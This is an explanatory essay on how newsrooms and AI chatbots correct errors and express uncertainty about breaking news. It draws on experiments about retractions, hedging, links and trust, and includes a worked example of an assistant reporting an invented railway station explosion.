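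A correction is better placed at the top of an article, since many readers never reach the bottom. The American Press Institute recommends making a correction about as prominent as the original story. It also warns against "foggy" wording that plays down the mistake and leaves readers confused or suspicious.

A quick correction protects people who read the story later. Tom Haines, who teaches journalism at the University of New Hampshire, told the Concord Monitor that correcting quickly can mean most people see the right information. People who read the first version and left are harder to reach. When the Associated Press corrects an error from a previous day, it asks every subscriber that used the wrong information to carry the correction.

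By these standards, chatbot companies mostly replace wrong answers without notice. ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture on 3 January and confirmed it on 5 January, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that OpenAI contacted people who had received the denial. Microsoft's Bing stopped showing summaries for the questions NPR had asked about, in effect withdrawing them without a notice.

### Whether corrections work, and what they cost

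*The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) tested a retraction on 2,862 Americans recruited online. Everyone first saw a simulated Twitter feed in which the Canadian broadcaster CBC told the story of a man who had left Toronto to become an executioner for ISIS. CBC had really run such a story and retracted it. Participants then saw a second feed, which contained CBC's retraction, a tweet from someone else questioning the story, both tweets in either order, or neither.

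Among people who saw neither tweet, 63.3% still thought it accurate that a Canadian had become an ISIS executioner, compared with 53.2% of those who saw only the outside criticism and 19.0% of those who saw only the retraction. The researchers also measured the accuracy of beliefs and trust in CBC on four-point scales.

| What participants saw | Accuracy of belief | Trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraction only | +0.86 | −0.11 |
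| Outside criticism only | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, criticism first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

To compare the two effects of a retraction, the researchers used Cohen's d, which is

d = (difference between two group averages) / (standard deviation)

By a common rule of thumb, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The gain in accuracy was 0.91, and the loss of trust was 0.12.

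Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, told Nieman Lab that an outlet that leaves others to point out its error is "going to take the hit anyway". The figures only partly support this. Criticism alone lowered trust by 0.06 points, while criticism plus a retraction lowered it by 0.14 or 0.17. Admitting the error therefore reduced trust further, though not by much compared with the gain in accuracy.

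Some loss of trust is also reasonable, because the reader has just learned that the outlet published something unreliable. The loss may be greatest among loyal readers, since trust in CBC fell furthest among participants who had trusted the media most.

The researchers tested only one story, from an outlet that few Americans know well, and measured opinions immediately afterwards. They tested a full retraction, and a small correction might reduce trust less. The only earlier experiment they found, from Sweden, used a minor error about the cost of a water park, and including a correction did not increase readers' trust in the news.

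*Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* describes two experiments in Chile with 1,472 participants in total. Fact-checks of political claims reduced false beliefs by similar amounts in every format tested. They also made people trust news less and see the media as more biased, especially when the fact-check contradicted a falsehood that suited the reader's politics. This is only indirect evidence about corrections, because the outlets were not correcting their own stories.

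None of these experiments involved a chatbot. If the results carry over, a company that corrects its assistant's mistakes should expect much better-informed users and slightly lower trust. The loss of trust hurts the company while its users get most of the benefit, which may help explain why so few corrections appear.

### Why a corrected error can linger

The simplest reason is that most people never see the correction. Using Freitag and colleagues' figures, if a share v of the original readers see a retraction, the share who still believe the story is

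63.3% − v × (63.3% − 19.0%)

If one reader in ten sees the correction, belief falls only to 58.9%. Better wording could help only a little, because belief would still be 57% even if the correction convinced everyone who saw it.

Some people who remember a correction still reason from the error, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers who could recall the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the fire.

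One explanation is that the correction removed the cause of the fire without giving another, so readers went back to the only cause they had. The effect shrank when the reports supplied another cause, such as evidence of arson. Another explanation is that people remember a vivid claim more easily than its later correction.

This is a particular problem with breaking news, because the true cause may take days to emerge. "It wasn't a bomb, but nobody knows what it was" leaves the event unexplained, as the empty closet did with the fire. That is a good reason to hold back a dramatic claim in the first hour instead of relying on a later correction.

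The 19% who still believed the CBC story after its retraction don't all show this effect. Some may have doubted the retraction. Others may have thought a different Canadian had become an ISIS executioner, and the question was only whether any Canadian had.

### Where the comparison with newsrooms breaks down

An assistant can't phone the police or send a reporter to the scene, so it can't confirm an event the way a newsroom does. It can only report that somebody else has confirmed it. The BBC told its website staff to avoid agency estimates of crowd sizes, which were hard to defend because BBC staff had not been present. An assistant is never present at the events it describes, so every figure it gives about a breaking story needs a source.

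The Associated Press (2022) asks its staff not to share unconfirmed material from other outlets on social media. An assistant gets all its news from other outlets, so it couldn't follow that rule strictly and still be of much use in the first hour of an event. It can pass on an unconfirmed report only if it names the outlet and describes the outlet's own source. Even this precaution can fail. After the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing, the Daily Star printed a photo of a girl who was supposedly missing, but she had been at home, and the caption gave the wrong name. The paper had relied on an agency, which had relied on a social media account.

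A newsroom also publishes the same text for every reader, so the first expert to spot an error can have it corrected for all of them. Outsiders can archive the page and show what has changed. Chatbot answers differ between users, as America.gov's did on the 2020 election. An expert may get a good answer while thousands of others get bad ones, and no single correction would fit all the bad ones.

An assistant is better placed than a broadcaster to make a precise correction. Its earlier reply is usually still on the user's screen, so it can point to the exact sentence that was wrong. It also has the user's question and can give the correction only to that user.

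### Ways to correct a private answer

The easiest step is to date the answer. "As of 8.30 am, police had not given a cause" stays true however late somebody reads it, and a reader who finds it at noon can see that it may be out of date. Some chatbots already do this sometimes, as Perplexity did when it wrote "as of late 2025" in its reply to Wired. A developer could have the software add the time of the latest search to every news answer, rather than relying on the model to include it.

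Assistants should also correct their errors later in the same conversation. The Associated Press corrects a mistake in a live broadcast during the same newscast if it can, while much of the audience is still there. Chatbots do change their answers when something in the conversation prompts them, such as a user's objection or a new search that contradicts them. Gemini 3 did this with Karpathy once it could reach Google. A better assistant would compare each new set of search results with its earlier replies and say plainly which sentence had been wrong, even if the user hadn't noticed.

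Many users won't come back, and only an alert could reach them. In January 2025, OpenAI introduced scheduled tasks in ChatGPT, which let users schedule a question to run later and receive a notification. This helps people follow a story, but they have to set it up themselves, and someone who has just received a confident denial has no reason to.

Volunteers on the social network X write and rate corrections called Community Notes. When a note appears on a post, X notifies people who had already liked, reposted or replied to the post. Grok's public replies are posts on X, so a note could in principle correct one, but it couldn't reach anyone who had asked Grok the same question privately.

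A chatbot company could send such notices itself, since it usually stores users' conversations, but it would have trouble identifying which ones contain the error. Suppose a million people ask about an event and 5% of them, or 50,000, receive a false denial. A program that finds 90% of the false answers and wrongly flags 2% of the others would send notices to 45,000 of the right people and to 19,000 people who had received a good answer. A cautious notice would help, such as "Some of our answers about this event were wrong before 6 pm, so please check yours." Some users would still object to the company searching their conversations for errors.

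A public log of errors avoids that problem. An entry might read, "On 3 January 2026, ChatGPT told some users that the United States had not captured Nicolás Maduro. This was false." Journalists could check the log, and anyone with an old screenshot of the false answer could find the correction there. Although the log would reach few of the people who were misled and would list only reported errors, it would cost very little.

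No major chatbot company appears to keep such a log. Meta came closest when it explained its assistant's replies about the Butler shooting, but it did so in a single statement, and only after a political scandal. Outsiders such as Full Fact have published lists of errors they found, but these cover only the questions they chose to ask.

### An explosion at a railway station

Suppose something explodes at Eastmere Central, an invented railway station, at 8.10 am on a Tuesday, and a user asks an assistant whether it was a bomb.

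**After 20 minutes.** The assistant searches at 8.30 am. It finds a notice from the rail company and a local newspaper's interview with a passenger. It also finds dozens of social media posts, some of which blame a bomb. One post shows a wrecked platform, but the picture is four years old and comes from another country.

| Sentence in the reply | Rule behind it |
|---|---|
| "There are early reports of an explosion at Eastmere Central, but I can't tell yet whether it was a bomb." | Be explicit about what you don't know (Reuters) |
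| "The rail company said at 8.22 am that it had closed the station after an incident." | Attribute anything open to dispute (Associated Press) |
| "A passenger told the Eastmere Echo that she heard two bangs, but I found no official confirmation of that." | Show that an eyewitness's claim is unconfirmed (IPSO) |
| "I searched at 8.30 am and found no police statement, and early reports like these can be wrong." | Warn that first reports may be unreliable (Wikipedia's notice) |

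The reply should also link to the rail company's updates, which will soon be more current than the reply. It leaves out the picture because the assistant checked the date, as IPSO advises. It mentions a bomb only because the user did, and neither confirms nor denies that there was one. The user can see that nobody has published an answer yet, so the missing information doesn't seem to be withheld.

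After six hours, at 2.10 pm, the user returns and asks how many people have died and what caused the explosion. Police have held a news conference, and the health service has published its own figures. A newspaper has quoted one unnamed engineer who blames a gas leak, and a dozen websites have repeated the story. People on social media are naming a man as the bomber.

| Sentence in the reply | Rule behind it |
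|---|---|
| "Officials have reported between four and six deaths: police said four at 1 pm, and the health service said six at 1.40 pm." | Give a range when sources disagree (Every Casualty) |
| "Police said that 23 people were in hospital." | Attribute anything open to dispute (Associated Press) |
| "They said that they didn't yet know the cause." | Be explicit about what you don't know (Reuters) |
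| "One newspaper reports a gas leak, but its only source is an engineer it doesn't name." | Spell out a single source (BBC) |
| "Police also said that there was one explosion, not two as the passenger I mentioned earlier had thought." | Tell readers what an update has changed (Reuters) |
| "I searched at 2.10 pm, and police plan to speak again at 5 pm." | Date the information, and tell people what is coming next (Reuters) |

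The assistant counts the dozen websites as one source because they all repeat the same newspaper. It leaves out the supposed bomber's name because the user doesn't need it and naming the wrong person can badly harm someone innocent, as Grok's confirmation of the rumour about Michael Mallinson shows.

The sentence about the passenger is an update. The assistant had reported her account accurately and marked it as unconfirmed, so it has no mistake to admit there. But attributing a figure to police doesn't prevent an error in copying it, and the reply contains a new mistake of this kind. Police had said that 32 people were in hospital, and the assistant swapped the digits.

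On Friday morning, three days later, the user asks for the latest news. The assistant searches again and compares the results with its earlier replies.

| Sentence in the reply | Rule behind it |
|---|---|
| "Correction: on Tuesday I told you that police had said 23 people were in hospital, but they had said 32." | Label a correction as one (Associated Press), and state exactly what was wrong (Reuters) |
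| "The health service now says that five people died, because its earlier figure of six counted one person twice." | Make clear when the source made the mistake (Reuters) |
| "Investigators said on Thursday that a leaking gas pipe caused the explosion and that they had found no trace of a bomb." | Supply the correct information along with the denial (American Press Institute) |
| "They haven't said why the pipe leaked." | Be explicit about what you don't know (Reuters) |

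The assistant can now say there was no bomb, because investigators have looked for one and found another cause. Giving the true cause in the same sentence should also make users less likely to keep believing the bomb theory. The correction comes first, where the user will see it, and takes one sentence.

A user who stopped reading at 8.30 on Tuesday would have known very little about the explosion, but nothing in that reply would have needed correcting. Someone who left after the second reply would still have the wrong figure for how many people were in hospital, and no current chatbot seems to have a routine way of telling them about the correction.

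## What admitting uncertainty does to readers' trust

An assistant that writes "I can't tell yet whether it was a bomb" is accurate, but the company that makes it may worry that such replies put users off. Experiments partly support this worry, because people often rate a hedged answer lower than a confident one. But people can also make better decisions with the hedged answer, so a drop in trust doesn't always hurt the user.

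### Who gets news from chatbots, and how far they trust it

In 2026, 10% of people used AI chatbots for news every week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). For its latest yearly survey, the institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Only 1% called chatbots their main source of news. Growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports that use for news isn't rising in Britain or the United States, where researchers ran most of the experiments described below.

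Across all markets, 20% of people trust news from chatbots. The figure is 44% among people who use chatbots and 17% among those who don't, so the low overall figure mostly reflects the views of people with little experience of chatbots. The survey can't show whether using chatbots makes people trust them or people who already trust them are the ones who start using them.

Among people who use chatbots for news, 35% use them to get the latest news and 33% ask them to judge whether a news source is reliable. Suzgun and colleagues cite a survey in which roughly half of the US adults who got news from chatbots said they had seen information they believed was inaccurate, and about a third found it hard to tell what was true.

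### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a feeling, which researchers usually measure with a rating. Reliance is the act of using an assistant's answer. Calibration is how well reliance matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated user relies on right answers more than on wrong ones.

When an assistant admits uncertainty, readers may rely on fewer of its answers, but the answers they do rely on may be more accurate. As an invented example, suppose an assistant gives 100 answers about today's news, 80 right and 20 wrong. A user who sees no warnings uses all 100. If the assistant marks 25 answers as uncertain and the user ignores those, the accuracy of the remaining 75 depends on which answers it marked.

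| | No warnings | Warnings mostly on wrong answers | Warnings at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, out of 5 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Answers used | 100 | 75 | 75 |
| Right answers used | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong answers used | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Share of used answers that are right | 80% | 93% | 80% |

Well-placed warnings make the user miss ten right answers but avoid 15 wrong ones. Random warnings lower trust and reliance by the same amount, but leave the user with the same proportion of errors as before. A company that looks only at trust ratings can't tell these two kinds of warning apart, and would prefer a version with no warnings to either.

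The user in this example does nothing with an answer that carries a warning. A real user might look the answer up, and then even a badly placed warning could help.

### Ranges and vague words in news reports

The most thorough experiments on uncertainty in news predate chatbots. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people in total, and a fifth experiment on the BBC News website.

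In one experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some of those who read about unemployment saw only the official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The wording about uncertainty reduced trust in the number considerably (Cohen's d = 0.75). The range reduced it too little to distinguish from chance (d = 0.17).

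Pooling all four online experiments gives the following effects, again in Cohen's d and compared with a bare figure.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Sentence in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range lowers readers' trust in a number slightly, which is reasonable because they have learned that the number is uncertain. A sentence that says only that the number is uncertain leaves them to imagine how far off it might be. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that precision makes an admission of uncertainty look less like incompetence. If so, an assistant should be specific about what it doesn't know, which it can do in words as well as numbers.

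Readers were less sensitive to the amount of uncertainty. The second experiment halved or doubled the range and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot". None of these changes reliably affected how uncertain the number seemed, and trust changed only slightly. Readers were poorly calibrated, since a wide range should worry them more than a narrow one, but they had little context for judging whether a range was wide.

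Single words such as "estimated" and "around" didn't lower readers' trust, but they didn't make the number seem uncertain either. An assistant that marks a doubtful claim only with "reportedly" may also fail to convey the doubt.

In a field test on 15 October 2019, the BBC showed readers one of three versions of a live story about a rise in unemployment. The versions gave the new rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 readers answered a short survey. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19) but caused no detectable loss of trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. These readers had volunteered for the survey and already trusted the statisticians (5.28 out of 7 on average), so a less trusting audience might react differently.

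Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) got much the same result in a larger study on a more sensitive subject. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* tested COVID-19 figures on 10,519 people. Showing a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

These findings apply fairly directly to death tolls. Saying "Between four and six people died" should reduce trust in an assistant only slightly. The findings apply less well to whether an event happened, because the answer can't be given as a range. An admission of ignorance could also look much worse when the user already has the information. Nobody has a better figure than statisticians who admit uncertainty, but a user may have read on every front page that US forces have captured Maduro when ChatGPT doesn't know it.

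### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges in a chatbot's answers. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could search the web, and most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine. These answers were based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

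| | No AI | AI without hedges | "I'm not sure" | "It's not clear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Answered correctly | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Willingness to use the AI, out of 5 | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. A product team that measured only willingness to use it would have rejected the wording that helped users most. Participants' beliefs about the system's competence and honesty were nearly the same with first-person hedges (3.86) as without them (3.90).

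Even random hedges helped, probably because they prompted people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own web search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. Checking usually confirms a right answer and sometimes exposes a wrong one.

This benefit depends on how often the AI is wrong. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 points. When the AI was right, the hedge lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 points. If w is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, random hedging helps only when

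8.4w > 3.0(1 − w), which means w > 0.26

The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, well above that threshold. The chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested on same-day news were wrong on 3% to 11% of multiple-choice questions. On these figures, hedging every news answer would do more harm than good, so an assistant should hedge only answers that are more likely than usual to be wrong. The threshold is rough because the gain and loss behind it come from an exploratory analysis of small differences.

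Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones, but their evidence is weak. Of the two hedged groups, only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges. The two hedged groups differed significantly from each other only in their willingness to use the system.

A better reason to prefer the first person for breaking news is that it describes what the assistant knows, whereas "It's not clear", like "unverified", is a claim about the world. On the morning of 3 January, an assistant could truthfully have said "I can't tell" about Maduro's capture, but "It's not clear" would have been false. Users seem to notice the difference. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI had been uncertain, 21% of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group was more likely to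 blame conflicting sources or a hard question.

A few participants suspected a policy behind the hedge, such as avoiding liability or not giving medical advice, even though it was an ordinary hedge on a question that wasn't political.

Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after each of dozens of opening phrases. They did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Smaller differences between phrases are less reliable. The figure for "I'm fairly sure it's" was 68%, but every percentage quoted here is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then be four judgements.

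### What a reader can infer from an answer's wording

A hedge helps most when it appears on answers that are likely to be wrong. This requires wording that shows readers how confident the model is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 participants each saw 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

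Their main measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUC = P(confidence in a right answer > confidence in a wrong answer)

A coin toss would score 0.5, and telling right answers from wrong ones perfectly would score 1. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

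Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Their AUC, a measure of that ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". A chatbot that has little information about an explosion but writes five paragraphs of background may therefore seem better informed than it is.

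In a second set of experiments, the explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence regardless of the model's calculated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the judgements in which the two happened to match. In these cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates of the model's accuracy were closer to the true figure. This selection simulated a chatbot that matches its wording to its confidence, but no participant used one that did so throughout.

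Matching the wording improved participants' judgement but did not make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to correct the model. Kim and colleagues' participants could check doubtful answers by searching the web, which probably explains why hedges improved their own answers.

The models in the study are old, but *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that newer models are still overconfident on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and are underconfident on the easiest ones.

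Elbadry and colleagues found that a model's confidence can be as high for an outdated fact as for a current one. Matching the wording to that confidence could therefore mislead people about recent events. Wording based on dates, like Anthropic's, avoids this problem.

### Refusals earn no credit for caution

In an experiment by Nahar and colleagues, an AI's occasional refusals to answer did not make its other answers more believable. Participants rated its definite answers as no more accurate than those of an AI that always answered.

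People disliked each refusal, but their overall rating of the system, which covered trust, competence and usefulness, was about the same whether it refused none, two or four of the 18 questions. This suggests that an assistant may be able to decline an occasional question about an unfolding event without losing users' trust. However, the participants had first encountered the system only minutes before rating it, and they had no personal reason to ask the questions.

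Some people mind refusals more than others. Nahar and colleagues found that participants with a high need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over ambiguity, rated the refusing systems 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale than the one that always answered. These participants were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, so an assistant that guesses to please such users would harm people who are less able to spot a bad guess.

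Developers train models partly on people's ratings of replies. Nahar and colleagues warn that this can reward guessing, since participants preferred even a wrong answer to a refusal. Developers could counter this by having raters learn the right answer before they score a reply.

### Do people stop noticing standing disclaimers?

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Users probably stop noticing it, but there is little direct evidence of this.

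Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine or AI in *The Transparency Trap*. Each paragraph had a disclaimer at the top, a disclaimer at the end in small or bold type, or no disclaimer. Participants rated on a five-point scale how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average ratings ranged from 3.12 without a disclaimer to 3.40 for bold type, and the differences were not statistically significant.

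Todkar interprets part of this as banner blindness, the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a standard notice. But for the paragraphs about AI, the top banner scored 3.11 and no disclaimer scored 3.12, a difference far too small to support that claim. The measure is also doubtful, because people who saw no disclaimer still reported that one had moderately influenced them. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in it. A warning can evidently reassure people, though we can't tell from one comment how often this happens.

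The study also couldn't test what happens over time, since each person saw only about ten paragraphs in one sitting. Nahar and colleagues found that explanations help only when refusals are rare, but they measured how satisfied people felt, and those people may have read every explanation. To find out whether users start to ignore a notice, researchers would need to follow them for weeks and record whether they still acted on it when it applied.

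A permanent notice under every answer can't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, even if they keep reading it. At best it lowers trust in everything, as the random warnings did in the first table, or prompts some extra checking. A notice that appears only when a question concerns events near or after the cutoff is informative because it is usually absent.

### Links, dates and cutoff notices

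*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on the design of AI search. The researchers showed 4,927 US adults AI answers to nine questions on public affairs, from gun control to inflation. Some participants saw ordinary answers, and others saw the same answers with an added feature.

Links raised people's trust in an answer and their willingness to share it, and broken or invented links did so just as much as valid ones. This is bad for calibration because the links gave false answers the same boost as true ones. Links also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers. A link can both reassure users and let them check the answer, but only checking protects them from an error.

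In Li and Aral's study, coloured highlighting that marked how certain the AI was of each passage lowered trust, even when it marked some passages as highly certain. It also made people click less and spend less time. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, hedges led people to search the web more. This may be because Kim's participants had to give a correct answer, while Li and Aral's only had to rate what they read. Someone who needs to know whether their train station has exploded is more like Kim's participants.

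A general explanation of how AI search works had no average effect on trust, but it raised willingness to share among people with less education and those who had never used generative AI. The explanation came from Google and mentioned that high-quality web results reduce errors, so it was partly an advertisement. A blunter explanation might have had a different effect.

*Trust Me on This* (2026), a smaller user study, also found that naming sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources on subjective ones. Whether an event happened is a factual question, so links may raise trust in answers about breaking news.

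It is less clear how many people would follow the links. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original source. Only 9% used chatbots for news, so that is a little under half of users. People may overstate how often they click. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants clicked a link on about a third of questions but reported relying on the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some had apparently read only the titles. A link with an informative title, such as "White House confirms capture of Maduro", could therefore help people who never open it.

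Interest in the subject probably also affects whether readers check sources. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, gave 40 people news articles with no notice about the use of AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. In interviews, participants said interest in the topic was their main reason for checking sources, followed by trust. People asking about a dramatic event from that morning are presumably interested in it. The study concerned articles written with AI's help, so it provides little evidence about how detailed a notice of missing information should be.

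No published experiment appears to have isolated how a cutoff notice or a date on a chatbot's answer affects readers' trust. The nearest evidence is *Sword and Shield* (2025), a study of how people use chatbots to deal with disinformation. Participants noticed outdated or incorrect answers, which further eroded their trust in the chatbot. Leaving out the cutoff can therefore reduce trust too, but the study doesn't show whether a notice would have prevented the loss.

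### Three messages about the same gap

Consider three ways for an assistant to respond to Wired's question about Maduro if it has old training data and hasn't searched.

A general disclaimer would read, "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." A specific account would read, "My training data ends in September 2024 and I haven't searched, so I can't tell whether this happened." A third message would contain the same specific account, a link to a news agency and an offer to search.

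| Comparison | Has anyone tested it? | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer or none | Yes, in Todkar's small study; Li and Aral tested a general explanation | Little effect on trust |
| Hedge on a particular answer or none | Yes, on medical questions | Less willingness to use the AI, better decisions |
| Refusal with a reason or without one | Yes, on uncontroversial questions | More satisfaction if refusals are rare |
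| Links or no links | Yes, but on full answers | More trust and more checking, even if the links are bad |
| General disclaimer or specific account | No | The specific account should help users more |
| Specific account with or without a link | No | The link should improve decisions |

The last two estimates are inferences. The argument for the specific account is that it appears only when there is a gap, identifies the kind of gap, and avoids the vagueness that van der Bles and colleagues found to reduce trust. The main evidence for the link is the contrast between Kim's participants, who could check a doubtful answer and did better, and Steyvers's, who could not check and did not do better. Both arguments combine experiments that used different tasks, so a direct test could show either to be wrong.

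When an assistant offers to search, the user may reasonably wonder why it hasn't already done so, a problem that none of these studies covers. The assistant should normally search first and offer to search only in products where the user has to switch search on.

Van der Bles and colleagues' fourth experiment used figures on migration to Britain, a politically divisive subject. People who opposed immigration trusted the figures less from the start, but admitting uncertainty affected both sides similarly. This suggests that admitting uncertainty need not backfire when readers have strong political feelings. But participants had no reason to suspect the statisticians of hiding the number, a suspicion that chatbots have to deal with.

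Links may also work less well on political subjects. Li and Aral found that links raised trust significantly on three of the nine questions, including inflation, but not on gun control or immigration. Links also raised Democrats' trust more than Republicans'. An American assistant that answered a question about the attempt on Trump's life with a link might therefore reassure the people who were less suspicious to begin with.

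The experiments differ most from breaking news in what the user already knows. Most participants had no idea whether the answer they saw was right, but someone who has just watched the president announce Maduro's capture knows more than the assistant. If the assistant denies the capture, adding a general disclaimer won't make the answer credible to this user, because the denial is plainly false. The specific account of what the assistant doesn't know contradicts nothing the user has seen, so it should reduce trust less, although it may still make the assistant look useless.

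Researchers could test how admitting uncertainty affects trust with the method of *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), an experiment on labels that indicate how reliable a chatbot's answer is. Participants rated their trust in the chatbot, learned whether its answer had been right, and rated it again. With breaking news, users often learn the truth within hours, so the second rating would show whether they would come back. A chatbot that confidently denies a real event might well get a higher first rating than one that admits uncertainty, but a lower second rating.
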